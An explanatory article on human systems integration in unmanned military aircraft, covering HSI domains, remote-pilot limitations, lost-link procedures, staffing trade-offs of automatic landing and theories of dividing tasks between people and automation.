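# Human systems integration in unmanned systems and the division of work between people and automation

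## What human systems integration is and why unmanned vehicles need it

An unmanned system consists of a vehicle with no operator on board, the control station and data links people use to command it, and the people who operate and maintain the system. Human systems integration (HSI) is the part of systems engineering that designs for those people, from the first concept of a vehicle to its disposal. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed reconnaissance aircraft that the US Air Force has operated since 2007, illustrates who they are.

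A Reaper's basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator, who works the cameras and guides the weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the crew normally sits in the continental United States and reaches the aircraft by satellite, while a launch-and-recovery station at the forward base handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link. The Air Force calls this remote split operations and values it partly because fewer people have to deploy, though enough maintenance crews still deploy to support 24-hour missions. Cooke, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, add mission planners and the sites where analysts study the imagery, and consider such aircraft "not really unmanned". Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, went further on behalf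 of a NATO task group, holding that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion".

### Definition and origin

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95 of 1 April 2022 is the governing document for human systems integration (HSI) in the United States. The department, since renamed the Department of War, still listed it without amendment in its *DoW Issuances* in September 2026. The department's *Human Systems Integration* page repeats the instruction's definition of HSI as the "systems engineering process and program management effort" that analyses, designs and assesses requirements, concepts and resources for seven domains. Manpower, personnel and training concern the workforce, while human factors engineering concerns the design of equipment and tasks. The other three are habitability, safety and occupational health, and force protection and survivability.

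The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) reproduces rules that require a programme manager to plan for HSI from the first user requirements to disposal, and to document the trade-offs among the HSI domains. The aim is to get the best combined performance from hardware, software and people while holding down the total cost of ownership, which includes staffing the system and training people throughout its service life.

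Schwartz, Handley and colleagues recount in *Human Systems Integration* that engineers used to build the technology first and rely on training to make up for whatever people found difficult. The resulting equipment was hard to use and maintain, and it needed many people and a lot of training. Human systems integration grew out of dissatisfaction with this approach. In 1986 the US Army responded with a programme called MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), which made these concerns a standard part of the engineering in the purchase of new systems. The rest of the defence department, other armed forces and civilian agencies also adopted the practice.

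Britain's Ministry of Defence calls its version human factors integration. Its Defence Standard 00-251 also has seven domains, but they differ somewhat. Social and organisational factors form their own domain, and health hazards are separate from system safety. Schwartz and colleagues attribute such differences to how each organisation had already divided its staff, so the number of domains need not be seven. They also warn against confusing HSI with human factors engineering, which is one domain within it.

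### The seven domains

Human systems integration treats manpower and personnel as separate concerns. Manpower is how many people a system needs, and in which posts. A Reaper has two people at the controls at any moment, but a mission that runs around the clock needs several such pairs working in shifts, as well as people to launch, recover and repair the aircraft. Personnel covers the aptitudes, experience and qualifications those people must have. The Air Force puts a rated pilot, one with a formal military flying qualification, in charge of a Reaper, while other military systems have operators with no conventional flying experience. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (a chapter that shares its title with Cooke and colleagues' book), regards the need for such experience as far from settled. A service could cut the number of posts while raising the qualifications for each one,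 which would save manpower but create a new personnel problem.

Training then has to teach those people the skills the job demands that they lack on arrival. A remote pilot must learn some skills that ordinary flying does not require, such as managing a radio link, passing control of an aircraft in flight to another station, and deciding when to crash it deliberately in a safe place.

Human factors engineering fits equipment, displays and tasks to what people can perceive, decide and do. Hobbs quotes a pilot who meant to lower the landing gear but shut down the engine instead, because the two switches were side by side and the pilot was in a hurry. More careful training might have made that slip rarer, but moving one of the switches would have been a better solution.

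The remaining domains concern the welfare and protection of people. Under safety and occupational health, Cooke and colleagues point to crews injured by rocket launchers and manual recovery systems. They treat survivability as a lesser concern for drones, since nobody is on board. Force protection and survivability still matter, however, because launch crews and maintainers at a forward base are exposed to attack, although remote split operations reduce their number.

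Habitability covers living and working conditions, including those in the control room. Hobbs describes ringing telephones and casual conversation during landings, and cites a 2006 study by Thompson and colleagues that found boredom, low mood and chronic fatigue among pilots of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. The researchers attributed the boredom largely to the control station environment. Banning visitors and removing windows would deal with the distractions but probably make the monotony worse.

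Such trade-offs are why an integrating discipline is needed. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a display that overlays target waypoints on the camera picture. The overlay is meant to help the operator keep track of the mission, but it may also clutter the screen, add to the operator's work, and create new demands on training and selection. By their account, early military drone programs neglected HSI. The services fielded experimental aircraft early, and nobody had time to address HSI even as an afterthought. What attention there was went much more to the aircraft than to the ground station, which they compare to designing a plane without a cockpit.

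### What distance takes away

A pilot in a cockpit can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice gathering on the windshield, but a remote pilot relies almost entirely on screens. The camera, if there is one, may give only a narrow "soda straw" view. Hobbs cites one pilot who was apparently unaware that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Another described an aircraft with a stuck throttle that kept climbing when it should have levelled off at its assigned altitude. Because the gauges were digital and the data was delayed, the pilot could not tell that it was still climbing until it was 300 feet too high.

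An operator on board can also use the view from the window and the feeling of motion to help confirm what the vehicle's sensors indicate (Politowicz, 2023). Remote operators lack these sensations, so if they doubt a reading, they can compare it with little except other readings.

How much this matters for safety is uncertain. Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs (2024), in *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility*, note that aviation rules require a clear view from the cockpit but take hearing, balance and touch for granted. Nobody has catalogued in detail what pilots use those senses for, perhaps because pilots have always had them, so it is hard to specify what a control station should provide in their place.

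These losses all reduce situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018) describes a workshop where the researcher Mica Endsley listed ways that remote flying weakens situation awareness. They included poor imagery, difficulty working out where the aircraft is and which way it faces, and sensors that often point away from the direction of flight. Endsley also reported that several cameras and a wider field of view help.

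Operating remotely has some advantages, however. A crew on the ground may have more bandwidth and more sources of information than a crew in the air, and Draper and colleagues think that a well-designed interface could therefore give them better awareness than an onboard operator. Hobbs similarly argues that a remote pilot with a good display of nearby aircraft will almost certainly know more about them than a pilot who only looks out of the window.

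### Delay and lost link

A command from a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, mostly because of signal processing at either end. Confirmation that the aircraft has responded takes about as long to come back. By satellite, the round trip can take 1,000 milliseconds or more. Hobbs observes that delay is less of a problem for a hobbyist flying a model plane, who sees the result at once even though the command arrives late. Delays of less than 100 milliseconds can disrupt tasks that need continuous correction, such as steering.

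Transmission delay also disrupts conversation between a remote pilot and air traffic control, which usually passes through the aircraft's own radio. One pilot described waiting for a gap in busy radio traffic, pressing the talk button, and talking over someone else because the gap had closed before the transmission got through.

Lost link is the loss of the data connection through which the operator commands the vehicle. Hobbs divides it into three stages. First, the aircraft continues to follow its last command while an onboard timer measures the interruption. If the timer runs out, the aircraft begins a pre-programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. When the link returns, the pilot resumes control and must make sure that nothing entered at the console during the interruption causes a sudden manoeuvre.

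The pilot has to manage the risk of a lost link well before anything fails. If the link drops during a brief turn towards rising ground, the pilot can't command the aircraft to turn away. The stored procedure becomes outdated as the aircraft moves, and the pilot may need to revise it as often as every ten minutes. On one flight the crew did not revise it, and nobody discovered until the handover to the next crew that a lost link would have sent the aircraft through terrain. The timer setting is also a compromise. One pilot's aircraft kept losing its link, turning for home, regaining the link and turning back, burning fuel each time. The pilot set the timer to just short of the length of the mission, which stopped the turning but nearly disabled the safeguard.

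Operators can break the link themselves by flying out of range or behind a hill, choosing the wrong frequency or disturbing a cable. Kaliardos and colleagues rank human actions among the most common causes of link problems. They cite focus groups in which pilots recalled a hazardous event or an error, the same work that supplied the account of the radio gap. Such sessions are good for finding out what can go wrong but are a weak basis for estimating how often it does.

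### From steering to supervising

Virtually all large unmanned aircraft carry some automation, because an aircraft that needed constant steering would be difficult to fly by satellite and could not survive an interruption in the link. The pilot instead exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals, monitoring and intervening. Airliners also have autopilots, but their pilots can switch them off and fly by hand. Kaliardos and colleagues see the real novelty in aircraft that do not allow this, where the remote pilot can only instruct the autopilot and cannot set a bank angle directly. They ask what such a pilot needs to see on the display, since much of the information would concern things the pilot cannot control.

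Supervision can lower or raise workload, the demand that tasks place on a person compared with what that person can handle. Long quiet stretches lower it and produce the kind of boredom the Predator crews felt. Workload rises when a simple request takes many steps to carry out. When air traffic control asks an aircraft to identify itself on radar, the pilot of a conventional aircraft performs a single action, but the pilot of NASA's Ikhana, an unmanned research aircraft, needed seven steps using a trackball and pull-down menus.

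Situation awareness is also harder to maintain. Endsley told the workshop that decades of research indicate that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over successfully. This is a problem for designers, who are trying to make systems reliable. Draper and colleagues add that operators gradually lose skills they no longer practise.

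Somebody therefore has to decide which tasks a person does, which the automation does, and which they share or pass between them. This decision is called function allocation. Designers often describe the outcome as a level of automation, which rates how much of a task the machine does and how much authority the person keeps.

### One decision and its consequences

Suppose the designers of a small fleet automate routine flying so that one pilot can supervise five aircraft, which used to need one pilot each. This appears to save four pilots per shift. Then one aircraft loses propulsion. Kaliardos and colleagues, who use a similar case, suggest that the pilot could pass the other four to a team member and concentrate on the emergency. That requires a team member who is free at that moment and knows enough about four unfamiliar flights to take charge of them. A second emergency might have to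 wait. The number of people the fleet needs therefore depends on its most demanding few minutes, and cannot be reliably estimated from the quiet hours used to calculate the saving.

The job has changed along with the headcount. Steering matters less, and a good supervisor can quickly judge which aircraft needs attention and which can wait. Training has to include handovers between people who may not be in the same room, which are a known source of trouble. In one incident during ground checks, the receiving station had its power setting at 80 per cent and its parking brake off, and the aircraft jumped its chocks when that station took control. The risks have also changed. Automation may remove some steering errors, but switching between tasks tends to slow people down and increase their mistakes, and a pilot who has been watching five aircraft may not know much about the one that fails.

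Automation can even increase the need for staff. At the same workshop, Kathy Abbott of the US Federal Aviation Administration recalled the Navy's experience with the littoral combat ship, a crewed warship with a good deal of automation. The Navy found that it needed more staff than it had expected, and more senior staff, so both manpower and personnel requirements rose after a decision about automation. Abbott made the remark in a discussion and gave no figures, and her example is a crewed ship rather than a drone.

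### Why the kind of evidence matters

The consequences of such a decision appear at different times, and so does the evidence about it. Before a vehicle exists, a programme can analyse missions and tasks, apply theory and model workload. These analyses are easy to revise, but they depend on assumptions about what people will do. A simulator or prototype allows experiments with real operators, although Kaliardos and colleagues see a basic difficulty in generalising from the particular scenarios, aircraft and teams that researchers choose. Field trials add real weather and radio links. Accident and staffing records accumulate only once a system is in service, too late to inform its original design. Studies of selection and training can follow people into the job only once that job exists.

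It therefore makes sense to judge each kind of evidence by its own standards, and to take the kinds in the order a programme can obtain them, since a design team can fairly answer only for what it could have known at the time. The order is loose because the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering advises HSI staff to begin a new programme's list of risks with the problems of older systems, so one vehicle's accident record may be the earliest evidence available for the next.

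## Design analysis over a vehicle's life cycle

Before an unmanned vehicle exists, an HSI team mostly produces documents, and each is useful only while someone can still act on it. A good description of the future operators can change the control station during design. Once the service has bought the stations, the same description can only affect whom the service selects as operators and how long they train.

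Suppose that a pilot stands beside the runway and lands a small aircraft by eye with a hand-held controller, and that the programme is considering automatic landing instead. Real programmes have made this choice in different ways. *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, a chapter of a 1996 Air Force study, contrasts the Predator, which needed manual take-offs and landings, with the DarkStar, whose developers planned to automate everything from taxiing onwards. The study group attributed such differences to the assumptions of designers and other decision makers. It found little evidence that human factors specialists had played a substantial part in designing any of the unmanned aircraft it reviewed.

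### What the team produces, and for whom

The Department of War still offers its programmes the HSI Guidebook of May 2022. The table follows that guidebook and *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a reference article from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers. The right-hand column applies each product to the landing.

| Product | Main users | What it can still change |
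|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | People who write requirements and compare candidate systems | Whether the aircraft needs a runway, and how many hours a day somebody must be ready to land it |
| Description of intended users | Designers, personnel staff, testers | Whether the design may rely on flying skill |
| Task analysis | Display designers, trainers, safety engineers | Which parts of the landing the pilot keeps |
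| HSI plan | Programme manager, chief engineer, contractor | Which studies, tests and backup designs the contract pays for |
| Manpower estimate | Cost estimators, manpower officials | Whether automatic landing is worth its price, and how many posts go into the budget |
| Training plan | Service schools, budget staff | Simulators, practice time, rights to the course material |
| Hazard analysis | Safety engineers, the official who accepts the remaining risk | The abort control, the area to keep clear, the backup |
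| Usability tests | Display and software designers | Screen layout, alerts, sequence of steps |
| Operational test | Independent testers, the official who approves fielding | Whether to field the system, restrict it or send it back |
| Review after fielding | Operating units, schools, the next programme | Software, procedures, staffing, the next vehicle's requirements |

The concept of operations describes how a unit will use the vehicle, from where and for how long, and it largely determines the size of the crew. At about the same time, the programme formally compares candidate systems. DAU wants HSI specialists to review the parts of that comparison that cover manpower, personnel and training. This may be their best chance to influence the crew, because the choice of aircraft largely determines who can fly and repair it.

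The description of intended users, called a target audience description in American documents, covers the people the service expects to have when the vehicle arrives. It records their number, aptitudes, body measurements, eyesight, hearing and security clearances. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering advises programmes to check it against recruiting trends and personnel policy. For example, when the rules on women in combat changed, designers had to accommodate a different range of body sizes. If a design demands more than these people can do, the programme can change the design or raise the entry requirements for the job.

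In task analysis, analysts break the mission into functions, assign each function to people, hardware or software, and divide the functions assigned to people into tasks. Assigning functions is a large subject with its own theories. For each task, including maintenance tasks, analysts record what the person must perceive and do, how quickly, with what equipment and in what conditions. They quantify these requirements where they can.

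In *Human Systems Integration and Automation Issues in Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, McCauley and Matsangas (2004) of the Naval Postgraduate School worked through one such task, spotting a target in a small drone's video. In an earlier laboratory experiment, people had taken an average of 2.8 seconds to find a target in a photograph of a natural scene. A camera that points straight down with a 30-degree field of view covers about 82 metres of ground from 500 feet. An aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in 2.9 seconds, so a stationary target stays on the screen barely longer than the average search time. From 200 feet, it stays for only 1.2 seconds.

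Flying higher also caused problems. In trials at Camp Roberts in California, the researchers found that from about 2,000 feet, targets were too small to detect with a fixed camera, and mild turbulence made the picture jump by nearly a full frame several times a second. A shock-mounted camera that could pan and zoom did far better but weighed more. McCauley and Matsangas therefore recommended starting with the observer's needs and working back to the sensor. This is practical only while designers can still change how much weight the aircraft carries.

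### Plans, contracts and tests

A programme needs its HSI plan before it enters engineering and manufacturing development, when a contractor turns the chosen concept into a detailed design. The plan sets out who will do which analyses, the requirements, and how the programme will handle the risks. Cowen and Kaiwi (2010), in *Key Human System Integration Plan Elements for Command & Control Acquisition*, describe the plan as a "living document" that also provides an audit trail of decisions.

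However, a plan binds the contractor only through the contract, so the wording of the requirements matters. One of Cowen and Kaiwi's sample requirements is that operators can perform mission-critical tasks within limits of accuracy and time, which a tester can check once someone supplies the limits. Another is that "Human error will not degrade the reliability of systems", which no practical test could establish. *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies* gives the lack of firm contractual requirements for human performance as one reason why Air Force programmes had so often compromised on human factors work.

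Standards supply some of the missing contract language. SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) lists numbered contractor requirements that a programme can select from. According to SAE International, the defence department adopted the original version in September 2021 as its preferred basis for HSI contracts. The main tasking document for human factors engineering is MIL-STD-46855A, which dates from 2011. Document Center's *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* lists it as current and last validated in December 2020. MIL-STD-1472H gives the detailed design criteria, and MIL-STD-882E covers system safety.

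In 2019, SAE's committee found no standards for manpower, personnel, training, habitability, or force protection and survivability. In May 2025, *SAE International G-45 HSI Committee Process Standards at HSI and Domain Levels* (Stohr and Merriman, 2025) described a set of process standards for HSI and its domains.

The manpower estimate and the training plan both go outside the programme office, because other people have to provide the posts and the schools. The Under Secretary's office warns managers not to overestimate a manufacturer's ability to produce military training. It also warns them to buy the rights to copy and modify the course material, because the service's own schools cannot sustain the course without those rights.

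Hazard analysis identifies the ways a vehicle could injure people or damage equipment and rates each by severity and probability. Engineers first try to design the hazard out. If that is impossible, they add protective devices or warnings, and rely on training and protective equipment for the remaining risk. Analysts may also estimate how likely a person is to make a mistake on each critical task. The available remedies depend on timing. Once the console is built, for example, the practical way to deal with two easily confused switches may be to label them.

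The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) calls for "frequent and iterative" checks of usability by end users, under defined operational conditions. A programme can begin these with mock-ups, when controls are still easy to move. The operational test comes much later and informs the decision to put the system into service. Its participants should resemble the intended users and have the same training that units will receive. A test flown by the manufacturer's pilots would show little about whether those users can land the aircraft.

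After fielding, the programme is supposed to check whether the training works and whether people operate and maintain the vehicle as its designers expected. An independent logistics assessment takes place every five years, or more often if ordered. At that stage, the programme can still change software, procedures and staffing fairly easily, while a new control station may have to wait until the next vehicle.

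### Automatic landing across the domains

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the unit flies around the clock and always keeps a dedicated landing pilot on duty. If each person supplies 32 productive hours a week, after leave, sickness and other duties, filling that seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people, or six posts when rounded up. Removing the seat therefore removes six posts, which explains much of automation's appeal to people who manage manpower budgets.

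Automatic landing saves posts only if it removes a separate seat. If the pilot who supervises the rest of the flight also lands the aircraft, automation makes that job easier, but the seat must still be filled 168 hours a week and the unit saves no posts. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed working week. A seat needs 4.94 people, and so five posts, if each works 34 productive hours, but 6.2 people, and so seven posts, if each works 27. Slightly underestimating leave or illness can therefore make the estimate wrong by a whole post per seat.

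Maintenance offsets some of the saving. The landing system might include a ground beacon, sensors on the aircraft and software that needs regular updates. If these add 20 hours of work a week, they require 20 ÷ 32 = 0.63 of a person. Existing technicians could do this work if they have time to spare. Otherwise, the unit needs another technician and the saving falls to five people. If the unit wants a dedicated beacon technician on duty around the clock, it needs six people to fill that new seat, which cancels the saving.

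Automating the landing also removes some training and adds other training. If manual landing takes six weeks to learn and the unit replaces two of its six landing pilots each year, automation saves twelve trainee-weeks a year, along with instructors' time and the aircraft that students break. But technicians need a course on the new equipment, and the supervising pilots must learn to recognise a bad approach and abort it.

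If the automation fails in flight, a supervisor who has never landed the aircraft by hand probably cannot do so, and one who learned two years ago and has not practised since may do little better. The unit could maintain the skill by having the pilots who supervise the flights practise landing by hand. Six pilots supply 192 productive hours a week for a seat that needs 168, which leaves each of them four hours to practise. A fifth hour each would require a seventh pilot, and even the four are available only if the unit has not already committed them to other work.

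Designers could instead make the landing skill unnecessary by providing a second, independent landing system, a parachute, or an agreed crash site. For a cheap aircraft, crashing may be the sensible choice if the site is clear of people. The Under Secretary's office asks for a study of which tasks carry the highest risk of skill decay, and for design alternatives in case new technology meant to reduce staffing does not perform as hoped. Both bear directly on this decision and are most useful before the landing pilots' posts are cut from the budget.

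The choice of backup affects both operator selection and the station's controls. If people remain the backup, the service must keep selecting them for hand-flying ability, and the station must keep controls good enough for landing by hand. Otherwise, the service can drop both requirements, although the supervisor still needs a clear picture of the approach and an obvious way to abort it.

Safety improves in one respect because nobody has to stand beside the runway. But *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies* argues that automation moves human error to preflight work and the remote operator's position. A wrong runway height entered before take-off could well replace a misjudged touchdown. For force protection, the unit exposes one fewer person at a forward airstrip, unless a technician has to go out to tend the beacon. The effect on habitability is small on land and larger aboard a ship,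 where five or six fewer people need bunks.

### What programmes have done

The small aircraft that McCauley and Matsangas studied closely resembled this example. The Army at the time assigned up to 24 people and three aircraft to each system, usually with one aircraft flying. Two operators worked at the controls, often joined by an image analyst and a unit leader. In interviews from an earlier study, operators had named launch and landing among their hardest tasks. McCauley and Matsangas proposed automatic take-off and landing as part of a wider mission management system, which they thought needed no new technology. They hoped the system would reduce accidents and shrink the 24-person unit. Since only a few people controlled the aircraft at any moment, automatic landing alone could have removed only some of the posts. McCauley and Matsangas also listed take-off and landing as tasks for people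 and automation to share.

At Camp Roberts, McCauley and Matsangas saw an accident roughly every other day, which they estimated as one for every 16 to 24 flight hours. Some aircraft ran out of fuel. Most had no fuel gauge, so operators had to estimate how long they could stay up, and they could run out if they stayed over the target a few minutes longer or if hot weather raised consumption. A task analysis that asked how the operator knows when to come home would have exposed the problem. McCauley and Matsangas reported that most small drones of the time had reached units without systems engineering, and that some purchases seemed to have bypassed government acceptance tests. Their accident rate is based on their own observations rather than official records, and they had no comparable drone developed with proper human systems integration to compare it with. The fuel gauge example is persuasive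 mainly because the link between the missing gauge and the lost aircraft is so direct.

HSI staff joined one small U.S. Coast Guard purchase near its start. The Coast Guard's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* describes their contribution to the logistics plan for drones that will fly from two classes of its larger cutters. They are providing guidance on training, including market research into training aboard ship, and checking that there will be enough people ashore to finish maintenance in the time allowed. They are also analysing the crew against the ship's other demands, including emergencies and general quarters, when everyone aboard has an assigned station. A drone operator who also belongs to a damage-control party cannot do both jobs at once. The Coast Guard lists the team's tasks but not their results, so it is unclear whether the analysis changed the crew or the purchase.

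*Human Systems and Enabling Technologies* cites the only audit figure on compliance, from June 1994, when the Air Force Inspector General found that 3 of 110 programmes complied with the department's HSI rules. The study group inferred that the Air Force seldom received a well-designed human interface. That goes further than the audit, which measured compliance across Air Force programmes in general and not the quality of drone control stations. A programme can neglect its paperwork and still build a good console. The audit does show that a written requirement had not been enough to get the work done.

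More recent evidence of the same difficulty comes from the Department of War's Joint HSI Working Group. According to the department, the group assessed HSI needs and called for tools and databases to support analysis early in a programme, standard practices across the services, and career paths for HSI staff.

### Whether HSI saves money

Advocates usually argue from individual successes. Pietryga (2018), in *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a briefing from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that redesigning the fuelling station of the C-17 transport aircraft cut the people needed to refuel it from three to one. He also reports that flight-line maintenance takes about 150 tools on the F-15 fighter's engine and six on the F-22's.

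These differences are substantial and plausible, but it is hard to tell from them how much money HSI saved. Reducing a refuelling team by two removes posts only if the service has no other work for those people, for the same reason that automating a landing does not always remove a seat. The F-22's engine is also a later design, so part of the difference may be due to two decades of better engineering. Pietryga gives neither the cost of the HSI work nor an estimate of what the designers would have produced without it. He puts human-related costs at two-thirds of all defence spending, which shows how much there might be to save but doesn't measure HSI's contribution.

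The broader claims are less detailed. The Under Secretary's office calls the payoff "enormous" and refers to numerous documented cases, including the F-22's engine again. Schwartz and colleagues quote the International Council on Systems Engineering on "substantial life cycle cost savings". Neither source gives a figure. Practitioners chose these cases and had good reason to choose successes. A stronger test would compare similar programmes that spent different amounts on HSI, checking each one's predicted staffing, training time and redesign costs against the actual results several years after fielding. None of these sources offers such a comparison. Early HSI work probably often pays for itself, because a design is cheaper to change before the fleet is built, but the average return is unknown.

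### Cheap drones bought in months

The costs of HSI are easier to see than the savings. Pietryga lists fourteen kinds of report that a programme can order from its contractor, and notes that "they all cost money". For a large aircraft, the expense is a small part of the total. But for a small drone that a unit buys off the shelf and expects to replace within two years, the analysis could cost more than the first batch of vehicles, and the drone might be obsolete before anyone approved the training plan. Existing guidance gives such a programme limited help. The department has six acquisition pathways, suited to different degrees of urgency and kinds of technology, but the 2022 guidebook leaves the HSI activities for each of them to a future edition.

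HSI practitioners reply that a small programme should do less HSI work rather than none. SAE International expects buyers to tailor SAE6906A to the type and complexity of the programme, and advises on fitting it to the pathways. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-46855A explicitly provides for small items of equipment and leaves room for judgement. NASA builds its HSI plans largely from products that systems engineers already need, such as a concept of operations and a clear allocation of functions, and does not intend the plan to duplicate others. For a cheap drone, the work might consist of a page on the intended users, a task analysis of launch, recovery and lost link, a count of the people involved, and a few days of trials with ordinary soldiers.

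Earlier fast programmes support the reply, because they postponed HSI work that still had to be done. In the 1990s the Pentagon used technology demonstrations to get new drones flying quickly. Contractors supplied the operators and support staff during development, so these programmes largely sidestepped manpower, personnel and training, as the *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies* study group observed. Military crews then had to take over, and the Predator's rapid adoption exposed personnel and training problems when the aircraft was already in demand.

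A low price per vehicle is also a poor guide to how much analysis a system needs. Operators cost the same whether the drone is cheap or expensive, and a seat staffed around the clock still needs six operators. Short product cycles weaken the case for perfecting a screen layout before the first delivery, because the next batch can correct it if someone collects the complaints. They weaken the case for early analysis of posts, schools and career fields less, because these take longer to change and may outlast several generations of drone.

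Recent reforms have pushed US military procurement further towards speed. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, gives new portfolio acquisition executives authority to move money and "quickly adjust system features" to deliver on time and under budget. A law firm's summary, *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, describes the accompanying orders as a shift towards speed, accountability and integration. In January 2026 the department replaced its process for setting military requirements, and in April it revised its instruction on the acquisition pathways, as DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records.

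Teams must still plan for HSI after these changes, but some of the instructions for doing so are out of date. Teams that follow the guidebook write their needs into the documents of the old requirements process, so they now have to work out where those needs belong in the new one. The executives' power over features could help or harm the equipment's users. For example, an executive could approve a better abort control in a week, or drop the backup landing system to meet a delivery date.

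## Theories and methods for dividing tasks between people and automation

During a task analysis, designers must assign each function to the pilot or the software. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, first ask whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. They work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and had reactor control rooms in mind, but the questions apply to any system. Designers can seldom answer yes to both, so people and machines share most jobs, and engineers have argued since the 1950s about how to divide them.

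Keeping an unmanned aircraft apart from other traffic is a good test case for the theories. People or automation must notice the other aircraft, judge whether the paths conflict, choose a manoeuvre and fly it, even when the radio link fails.

### Fitts's list

The best-known method comes from a study of air traffic control. In *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, Fitts (1951) listed eleven things that either people or machines do better. According to this list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing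 many things at once.

For avoiding other aircraft, the list gives a plausible first division of tasks. Software would scan the sky, because scanning is repetitive, and calculate how close another aircraft will come. The pilot would decide whether a speck is a glider or a bird, and whether to turn or climb when there is a storm on one side.

But the human eye's sensitivity to faint light is of little use to a remote pilot, who sees only what the camera captures and the link transmits. Some entries are also out of date. Few engineers would now rely on a person's memory to store every chart and frequency for a region, and Dickerson and colleagues note that machines now match or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. The most serious gap is the lack of quantities. To choose between pilot and software, a designer needs to know, for example, how often each would misjudge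 a speck at three miles with a particular camera in haze, but such figures rarely exist for a new design.

### Leftover allocation and the ironies of automation

Cost and technical feasibility often determine how tasks are divided. Under leftover allocation, designers automate every function they can at an acceptable price and give people the rest. On an unmanned aircraft, the rest might consist of talking to air traffic controllers, checking that the autopilot is working and dealing with unforeseen failures.

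Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can leave operators with a bad job. A designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator may have little support for doing them. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

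Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot it repeatedly. A former expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may also overshoot, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

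Taking over manual control also requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. According to Bainbridge, operators about to take manual control of a plant might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. A remote pilot who has to take over within seconds must act on whatever the screen shows at that moment.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing experiments published in 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, the operator cannot check them in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

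Bainbridge based her argument on other researchers' experiments, general reasoning and occasional anecdotes, such as one about an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched to manual control. There are few measurements of how often these problems occur or how much harm they do. The argument therefore helps designers identify what might go wrong but gives them little basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

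Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. Automation should also fail obviously, because a controller that corrects for a growing fault can hide it until operators can no longer recover. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice at intervening.

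How people and automation should respond to a failure depends on how fast it develops and whether the system can stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is easy and cheap. Many ground robots can stop where they are, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so a person or automation must keep it stable. If a failure develops within a few seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge concluded that a system should not be built if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

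### Levels and stages of automation

In Fitts's list, each function belongs either to a person or to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, where a person could hand over part of a job and keep the rest. The table shows the ten levels of their scale, from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, in the condensed form that later writers use, illustrated for an aircraft with traffic ahead.

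| Level | What the automation does | Example with traffic ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The pilot works out a manoeuvre and commands it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every available turn, climb and descent |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three manoeuvres |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows a right turn of 30 degrees |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft turns when the pilot presses "accept" |
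| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The aircraft turns after ten seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The aircraft turns and the screen reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The pilot has to open a log to find out about the turn |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The screen reports only large turns |
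| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The aircraft turns, with no report and no way for the pilot to intervene |

At level 5 of the scale, the automation needs the pilot's approval to make the turn, so it will not turn if the pilot is looking elsewhere, whereas at level 6 it turns unless the pilot vetoes it. Dickerson and colleagues call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

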